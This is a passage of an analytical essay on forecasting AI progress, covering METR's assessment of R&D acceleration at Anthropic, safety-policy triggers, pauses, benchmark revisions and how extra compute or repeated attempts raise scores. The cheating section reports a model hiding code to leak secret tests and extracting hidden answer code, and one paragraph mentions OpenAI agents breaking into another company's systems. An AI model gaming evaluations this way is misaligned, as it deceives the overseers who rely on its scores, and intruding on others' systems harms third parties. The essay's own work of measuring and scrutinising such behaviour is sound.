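People still disagree about whether another break occurred in 2026. Much of the argument is about AI's effect on its own development. If better models speed up the research that produces the next ones, growth may not return to its old rate.

In spring there was little evidence that AI-assisted research was speeding up progress. Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, but Todd offered other explanations. The score could be a fluke, or Anthropic could be catching up after a period behind its competitors. The company might also have increased its training compute by an amount it could not repeat, which would raise capability once without changing its growth rate. Todd considered such explanations the most plausible because the productivity gains from AI seemed too small to account for the jump. In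 *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI tools made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. Todd calculated that this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs computing power.

Todd said that Mythos's 80% time horizon would help to settle the matter. It should be about six hours if Anthropic's index was right. In May, METR put it at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half the prediction but twice the previous record, so both sides could still make their case.

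METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added much more data. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records on research and development (R&D), including test scores for unreleased models, and conducted about 15 interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On the company's index alone, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

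This is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in spring with the break at Opus 4.5, and far below the 4.28 it calculated with the later break. The higher estimate rested on a single jump and did not hold up as more models were added. The interval still allows a wide range of forecasts. If the earlier rate was 15.5 points a year, the new one is between 23 and 43.

The estimated rate also depended on how recent the data were. According to the blog thezvi, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more six weeks before METR's report. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) cites 1.7 from the documentation for Haiku 5.5 and explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished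 training between July and October.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that share very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain in one person's productivity is not the same as a gain in the company's pace. Infobae also lists reasons why the doubling could be an overestimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the baseline growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

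Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding information makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

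### Spending and the public index

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, describes sceptical reactions to Anthropic's progress from researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One objection was that Anthropic's capabilities seem to grow because of spending on computing power, which is growing even faster.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute may still account for most of the progress in every year, but if it grows at a steady rate, it cannot explain why progress sped up. METR's statement covers only training compute, so it doesn't rule out other spending as a cause. A company that pays for thousands of AI agents to assist its researchers is increasing both its use of AI and its spending, so crediting the speed-up to AI and crediting it to spending can describe the same cause. Forecasters need to know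 whether the speed-up depends on ever-larger budgets, because if it does, it will end when budgets stop growing. The evidence that would settle the question is missing from the public version, where the redactions include the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms, according to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*.

Epoch AI's public index shows steadier progress. At the start of 2026, its top score was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and was rising by 15.5 points a year. At that rate, it would have reached about 160 by the time of Mythos Preview in April. Outside analysts estimated Mythos's score at 161, and Todd heard that even this was slightly too high. However, the analysts had to convert this estimate from Anthropic's own scores, so it is not an independent measurement.

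The two indices can both be right. Epoch AI's index covers released models from all companies, while Anthropic's follows a single company and includes models that the public cannot use. A company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before without moving the overall frontier until it takes the lead. thezvi grants that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single step and the rate staying the same, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. If so, public data would show the change in rate only after companies release those models. The task mix may matter too, since Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to programming and work by agents.

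Records of actual work show slower growth. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from index scores with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extended METR trend would predict. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, so the two results are compatible, but forecasters cannot assume that the doubled rate applies to research work in general.

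### When a growth rate triggers a decision

Anthropic's safety policy makes the pace of progress a trigger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions. Overall capability must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause. In a stock-market filing that autumn, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it.

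The data do not show whether the ratio is above or below the threshold of 2, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The result also depends on the comparison period. If growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, the ratio to the fastest earlier rate is smaller than 1.9.

A risk assessment can also become outdated because it relies on an old growth rate. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that those models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the public report understated the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

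The size of the break is weak evidence about whether growth will keep speeding up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) revised his views strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, because AI was speeding up the work more than he had expected and was itself improving faster. He revised only moderately towards a runaway acceleration afterwards, which would require each improvement in AI to produce enough extra research to bring about a larger one, even with computing power held constant. A single doubling of the growth rate is consistent with both a permanent shift to a faster, steady pace and the start of a continuing acceleration. The two look much alike over the first year but imply very different forecasts for the second and third.

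### Pauses and slowdowns

A break in the trend can also slow progress. In August 2026, after its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models again, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

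The effect on a forecast depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If all progress stops for P months and then resumes at its old rate, the level stays below the original trend by a factor of 2^(P/T), where T is the doubling time in months. With a doubling time of four months, a two-week stop makes the original trend about 9% too high, which is far less than the error in a single measurement. A three-month stop makes it too high by a factor of 1.7. A lasting slowdown has a larger effect. If the doubling time rises from four months to eight, the original trend is too high by a factor of 2.8 after one year and 8 after two.

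The pauses of 2026 probably slowed progress less than this formula implies. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its training, and its competitors kept working. A pause at one company slows the frontier only if that company would otherwise have set the next record. METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the weeks before and after Amodei's appeal, and it still found progress at about twice the earlier rate.

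When a developer withholds a finished model, measurements of released models level off even though the developer's capability has not fallen. A forecaster who fits a trend to these measurements would see a slowdown, then be surprised when several months of progress appear at once. They are still the right measurements for planning how people outside the company might misuse AI, but they are out of date for judging the risks inside a company that already uses the model.

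Many forecasts assume that nobody will deliberately slow AI development. METR saw no evidence of significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it is not confident in that finding. The finding is about technical limits, and a government order or an agreement between companies could still change the pace. According to McCandlish, METR's researchers think development could accelerate further "by default". Extending a trend shows what will happen if developers carry on as before, but a planner also has to judge how likely they are to do so.

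Suppose a planner gives a 70% chance that capability keeps doubling every four months and a 30% chance that it slows to doubling every eight months. Over a year, capability grows eightfold in the first case and 2.8-fold in the second. The weighted average is 2.55 doublings, or 5.9-fold growth. Safeguards designed for that average would be too weak if the trend continued, which is the more likely case. Keeping the two cases separate makes this problem visible and makes the forecast easier to judge later. If developers do slow down and capability grows 2.8-fold, the eightfold figure may still have been a good estimate of growth without the slowdown.

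## When the test itself changes or runs out of hard questions

When a trend in test scores steepens, AI may be improving faster, or the people who run the test may have changed it. A forecaster who joins old and new scores without checking for this can mistake a change in the test for progress. Progress can also seem to have stopped when a test has no hard questions left, because all the strongest models then get nearly the same score.

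### What a score depends on

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast when AI would pass certain milestones. He found that the public record could not support the calculation without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the record itself. His sample covers 62 systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026. In simplified notation, he describes a score as

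Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score, and θ is the model's ability on the date of the test. The function h turns ability into a score, and each version of each benchmark has its own h. The score also depends on the protocol p (the prompts, tools and harness), the computing budget r, and the judge or scoring procedure j. The last term, ε, is noise.

Costa uses this equation, which he does not fit to data, to list what must stay the same before a rise in Y can count as evidence of a rise in θ. A change in any other term can change the score substantially. GPT-6 Astra scored either 99.9% or 62.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge, and Costa cites research in which replacing the judge changed the scores given to the same answers.

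### Corrections and new versions

METR has revised GPT-5's time horizon at least twice, although the model is the same. In August 2025, METR put the 50% horizon at 137 minutes. In January 2026, it replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with Time Horizon 1.1, and GPT-5's value rose to 214 minutes (METR, 2026). In March, METR corrected its calculations, which cut the values of recent models by up to 20%. By April, GPT-5's horizon was about three hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

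Mixing versions of the test distorts estimates of growth. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on the original version, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 320 minutes on version 1.1. A forecaster who compares these two figures will conclude that the horizon grew 2.3-fold between the two releases, but it grew 1.5-fold when both models are measured on version 1.1.

The March correction was smaller. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. But the correction lowered several recent values together, so averaging over those models does not remove the error from a forecast made in February.

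METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks. To estimate the trend since 2019, it combined their old values with new values for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. This is only weak evidence that the revision did not create the long-run trend, because the three oldest models strongly influence the slope and their values are the same in both calculations.

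Test makers also revise benchmarks to correct errors. Around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so Lee puts the highest legitimate score at about 93%. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult math problems, to address errors in 42% of them. The revision reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. The best score on that tier was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported. The two scores come from different problem sets, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise of more than 90 points.

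Flaws can also push scores in opposite directions. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had test cases that reject correct solutions. If those tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, which raises scores. A forecaster who has only the total score cannot separate the two effects.

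### Putting two versions on one scale

Linking places scores from two versions of a test on one scale, using models or items that both versions share. Costa uses a simple form:

g(new) = α + β × g(old) + ε

Here g is a chosen transformation of the scores. For time horizons, it is the base-2 logarithm, so each unit is one doubling. α and β are estimated from models that evaluators ran on both versions. (This β is unrelated to the slope of the time-horizon curve.) If β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves growth rates unchanged. Otherwise, growth appears faster or slower on the new version even for the same models.

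Costa compared seven systems that have values on both METR versions and found a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so one doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on version 1.1. A trend that doubles every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with a range of 5.0 to 6.9 months across the confidence interval. If growth measured on version 1.1 looks faster than growth measured on version 1.0, part of the difference may therefore come from the change in the test. Version 1.1 could still be the better measure, since it has more long tasks for comparing strong models.

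Seven systems are very few for such an estimate. Costa calculates that a sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. For the 21% he found, the chance was 63%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% departure, he would need about 31 systems with similar noise and a similar spread of scores. When small samples produce a significant result, they tend to exaggerate the effect, so the true slope may be closer to 1.

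The evidence still favours a slope above 1. Leaving out any one system gives a slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system accounts for the result. Costa's method also treats the old scores as exact, and random errors in them would usually make the estimated slope too low. Even so, a forecaster should not multiply every old growth rate by 1.206.

The choice of g can decide the answer. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro:

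| Scale used for both tests | Slope |
|---|---|
| Log-odds (logit) | 0.976 |
| Normal curve (probit) | 1.043 |
| Raw percentage | 1.312 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 |

On the first two scales, the new test looks like a shifted copy of the old one. On raw percentages, a one-point gain on MMLU goes with a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, as expected when scores on the old test are close to their limit. Log-odds suit scores with an upper limit, but that does not prove the two tests measure the same thing. MMLU-Pro has different questions, more answer options and more demanding reasoning. The slope near 1 on the log-odds scale is weak evidence of a simple shift, because with six systems Costa had only a 6% chance of detecting a departure from 1 as small as the one he saw.

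Results for individual questions would make it easier to link scores from old and new tests. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases (2026)* compares 66 older models on MMLU with 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored higher even though their test was harder, but total scores cannot show whether they were more capable or had seen similar questions in training. If evaluators published every answer, others could drop faulty questions and recalculate old and new scores on the rest. The paper's project has collected more than 10.7 million such responses, so the main obstacle is that few evaluators release them routinely.

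### When the hard tasks run out

MMLU shows how an ordinary benchmark saturates. Its best score was 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, so the differences between them could be noise. A trend fitted to those later scores would show almost no progress.

A time horizon has no upper limit, so it saturates differently. The estimate can keep rising, but its interval widens. The position of the horizon depends mostly on tasks that the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. For n tasks, the standard error of the logarithm of the horizon is roughly

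1 / (β × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

where β is the slope of the success curve and p the chance of success. The product p × (1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A task that the model completes 99% of the time gives only 4% as much information as one at the horizon. With a slope of 0.86, as in the earlier example, the 95% interval extends this far in each direction:

| Tasks near the horizon | Factor above and below the estimate |
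|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 43 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 7.7 |

These figures assume that the slope is known and that results on different tasks are independent, so the real intervals are wider. They are also lopsided when long tasks are scarce, because only failures on long tasks can rule out a high value. METR (2026) says its intervals historically ran from about half the estimate to about twice it. For Opus 4.5, on version 1.0, the estimate was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more lopsided. It ran from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12 hours, so the estimate was 2.3 times the lower end and the upper end was 5.5 times the estimate.

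Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the Opus 4.6 estimate from 14.5 hours to about eight or 20. METR's later estimate is about 12 hours, which is 17% lower and matches the size of the reduction from the March correction.

The human times are also uncertain. Only five of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 had times measured from people completing them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as one reason not to take the Opus 4.6 figure literally. If a task that METR counts as 16 hours takes a person eight, a model that completes it appears more capable than it is. METR computes its intervals by resampling the tasks, which does not correct a systematic error in the task lengths.

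The choice of tasks affects all models alike, so METR can be more confident that Opus 4.6 beats an earlier model than that its time horizon is 12 hours.

METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon. A forecaster who enters "16 hours" as an ordinary data point will bias the trend downwards. If the true value was 30 hours, the baseline is 0.9 doublings too low. Statistical methods for censored data can treat the 16 hours as a minimum instead. The model's 80% horizon, at about three hours, was easier to measure because METR had more tasks around that length. Forecasters can keep using the 80% series for longer, although both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

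### Why new hard tasks are scarce

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this loss of information with a formula. The power of a question to separate the leading models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question, c is the capability of the best models, and z is the extent to which developers or models can anticipate the question, for instance because it appears in training data. The function φ peaks when difficulty matches capability. As c rises, a fixed set of questions becomes worse at distinguishing the best models from one another. The model also assumes that the cost of writing a question increases ever faster with its difficulty. This is plausible, but because the model assumes it, the model can't be evidence that hard tests become more expensive.

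Extending METR's tests to much longer tasks could be expensive. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and the longest task in the later suite took about 30 hours. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks of work to take part.

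Developers can also train their models on the kinds of tasks that remain. *How to game the METR plot* observes that many tasks in the important length range were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning projects, which companies can buy as training material. Because that range has only 14 tasks, one or two extra successes would noticeably raise a model's horizon. *How to game the METR plot* offers no proof that any company has done this.

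A test can also be too hard. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of professional tasks on which the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero in law, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), so the law tasks cannot yet show which model is better. Claude Opus 5.5 led overall, but GPT-6 Astra led after excluding the three fields where safety filters blocked some models' work. A low top score leaves plenty of room for future progress, but the scores can still reflect factors other than capability, such as safety filters.

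Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that forecasters cannot extend a trend on a test that does not exist yet, and that tests hard enough for future models have usually not been written. A forecast several years ahead therefore needs a scale that can include new tasks and some way of linking them to the old ones.

### How cheating changes a score

Some models do well on hard tasks by exploiting the test. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks before OpenAI released it, and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

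The resulting time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, and METR did not consider its figures robust. A made-up example shows why. Suppose a model makes many attempts at ten-hour tasks. It solves 40% honestly, fails 40%, and cheats on the remaining 20%. With a slope of 0.86, the success rate at this length implies these horizons:

| How the evaluator scores cheating | Success rate | 50% time horizon |
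|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 40% | 6.2 hours |
| Leaves the attempt out | 50% | 10 hours |
| As a success | 60% | 16 hours |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, but the highest horizon is 2.6 times the lowest. Scoring cheating as failure gives a cautious estimate, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Scoring it as success gives credit for work the model did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts works only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not have solved, which is doubtful if it cheats when it gets stuck.

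METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A new prompt could therefore change the measured horizon even if the model's ability stays the same. In Costa's equation, two horizons are comparable only if both p and j are the same.

### METR's newer tests

METR has since moved beyond its old suite. In September, it evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks for its capability tests. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks are far too few to fit a time-horizon curve, but they can provide evidence on a narrower question.

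*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is a larger update. It adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

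The new tasks let METR measure beyond the 16-hour limit it had in May. But a value of about 40 hours on the new suite is not directly comparable with "at least 16 hours" on the old one. To measure growth, a forecaster needs results from models that METR ran on both suites. Results on longer tasks also depend more on estimates of how long humans take, because of the costs Lee describes.

The update also includes more open-ended work, on which the models did much worse. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader range of tasks and was not surprised by the failures. Open-ended tasks are harder to saturate, but they rely on human judges. If METR replaces those judges or changes their instructions, later scores may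 shift for that reason alone.

### Few overlapping records, mostly from one source

A forecaster can avoid release dates and ask how capability grows with the computing power used in training. That requires both numbers for the same models, and Costa found very few such cases:

| Systems in the sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed | 8 | 26 | 7 |
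| 35 open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 |

All the open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate. But METR's published horizons in the sample cover only closed models, whose developers rarely disclose their computing power, so the missing data are far from random. None of the closed models released in 2026 has a compute estimate, so a forecaster who applies the relationship between compute and horizon to current models has to assume that it has not changed since the older models were released. METR also warns that it may skip some releases, even of closed models, because its capacity is limited.

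Most of the results also come from one source, METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which accounts for 52 of the 71 quantitative findings in Costa's sample (73.2%). Costa squares each source's share of the findings and adds the squares, which gives 0.542. The inverse is 1.85, so the findings are more concentrated than if they came equally from two sources, although 16 contributed.

METR's results share tasks, human times and a method of analysis, so they can share errors too. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people who supplied the human times were a small, biased sample. If those people were uniformly twice as slow as typical professionals, all the time horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. If the bias is larger on long tasks, the doubling time is wrong too, and detecting that error requires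 different tasks and different people, because testing more models on the same tasks will not reveal it.

Costa's percentages describe his own sample, which he chose partly to compare computing power with METR's horizons. METR's share is therefore larger than it would be in a general survey of AI evaluation. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, draws on dozens of benchmarks. Costa's audit is also a single-author preprint that covers only public evidence, and developers may have much fuller records. His finding that compute and capability data rarely overlap is more persuasive than the exact 73.2%, because it follows from what developers disclose and which models METR tests.

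### Forecasting with an imperfect test

Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark says almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Costa draws a milder conclusion. He thinks that imperfect measurements can support a forecast if the forecaster states what the number refers to and where extrapolation begins. A usable forecast should specify:

- the target, and the benchmark version on which someone will measure it;
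- the model, harness, computing budget and scoring rule;
- how the forecaster linked older versions;
- how many models have the data behind the trend, and how many independent sources supplied them;
- how the method performed on past data, including periods when the test changed.

The forecast "AI will do week-long tasks by 2027" doesn't specify the test, the required success rate, or how to score cheating. A forecast that a public model will reach a 50% horizon of 40 hours on METR's November 2026 suite, with cheating scored as failure, is much easier to check. If METR revises the suite, forecasters can link the old and new versions and restate the prediction.

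How much these choices matter depends on the decision. If a revision raises every horizon by a factor of 1.5, and the horizon doubles every four months, the forecast date for reaching a fixed level moves by 2.3 months. A change in the growth rate matters more over long periods. At one doubling every seven months, six and a half doublings take almost four years, but they take about eight months less if growth on the new version is 1.206 times as fast. Such an error may be tolerable in a plan for the next decade. But a safety rule that takes effect at a particular horizon needs a fixed test version and scoring method, because a revision could otherwise trigger it without any change in the models.

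## When the same model can do more than it did under test

Even when the test version and scoring rule stay fixed, a score measures only what a model did in one setup. People can later give the same model more computing time, better tools or more attempts, and it may complete tasks it failed under test. These gains don't require a new base model, the large, expensive network that a developer trains before adapting it. A forecaster who watches only for new releases will miss them.

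Elicitation is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and computing budget that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular kind of task.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but when a model fails, either it lacks the ability or the evaluators did not bring it out, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. When GPT-4 Turbo was first tested on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type. In a new harness called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

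An early attempt to measure such gains is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They sorted the methods into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work), choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. To compare them, they calculated a compute-equivalent gain:

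gain = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a plain model would have needed to match the enhanced one. Most of the methods had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on factual and mathematical questions with about one-twentieth of the training compute.

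John Crox estimates that effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 5 is worth about eight months of progress and a gain of 20 about 15 months. But these methods often help with only one kind of task, whereas extra training helps with most. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Forecasters cannot add all of these gains to a current model's score, because developers have since built some of the methods, such as step-by-step reasoning, into the models.

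### More computing per task

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and evaluators usually cap the number a model may use on each task. A model that reaches the cap fails, even if it was making progress.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, based mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested how much these caps matter. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models from May 2025 to March 2026 on five benchmarks, all in the same simple harness. They raised the caps, had the models summarise earlier work when their memory filled up, and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without.

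The table shows the average gain from raising the cap from the top of the usual range to the study's limit.

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
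| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large budgets, so the study increased them by less. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but it measures that gain from a budget of one million tokens, well below the top of the usual range. HealthBench scores barely improved even with 625 times the usual budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

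Low token caps especially distort time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that on software and cyber tasks, agents use thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. For the strongest models, the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The difference is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, so a new result from a small budget can be as far off as a year-old result.

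The token cap also affects the measured pace of progress, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Applying that ratio to the 4.7-month doubling time AISI measured at 2.5 million tokens would give 2.9 months, though this is only a rough conversion because the two estimates cover different periods. The benefit of extra tokens differs between models, so a forecaster cannot correct old low-budget scores by multiplying them all by the same factor.

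Measuring the full effect is expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens. Runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so runs 25 times as long might cost $250. An attacker with one target could easily afford that, but an evaluator running 100 tasks ten times each would pay $250,000.

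### Many attempts at the same task

A user can also run a model several times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds 5% of the time, it fails 95% of the time, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is 0.95^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.95^n

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50, assuming that attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success.

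A benchmark average of 5% rarely means that every task has a 5% chance. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the formula holds for single maths problems and for single attempts to break a model's safety rules. The average over many tasks rises more slowly because a few very hard tasks stay unsolved. Here are two made-up benchmarks with the same starting score:

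| Attempts per task | Every task has a 5% chance | Half have a 10% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% |

Real results show the same slowdown. In *Large Language Monkeys*, an early study of repeated attempts (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), one open model solved 15.9% of software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every attempt at every problem had a 15.9% chance of success, five attempts would have been enough to reach 56%.

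Software tests could confirm those solutions automatically, but maths word problems had no such check. Brown and colleagues found that a small model, given 10,000 attempts at each problem, produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of them. When they used majority voting or a scoring model to pick one answer per problem, at most 41.4% of the picks were correct, barely more than with 100 attempts.

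An imperfect check also limits the gain. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing the check. If the user keeps trying until an answer passes, that answer is correct with probability

p / (p + f)

With p at 5% and f at 2%, this is 71%, and more attempts do not change it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that when the checks are faulty, no number of attempts lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. The problem is worse on hard tasks, where p is small. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also found more false positives on harder maths benchmarks. Repeated attempts are therefore most worrying where success is obvious, as when an attacker gains access to a computer. Even there, a failed attempt may alert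 the defender and make the next one less likely to succeed.

Falling prices make this method available to more people. At $10 per attempt, someone with $50 can make five attempts, and a model with a 5% success rate gives them a 23% chance of at least one success. If the price falls to $1, they can afford 50 attempts and have a 92% chance. The original test result would then be an outdated guide to what $50 can buy, even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

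But repeated attempts may help newer models less. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten runs raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did better with one long run. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the tokens across runs.

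### How much the harness matters

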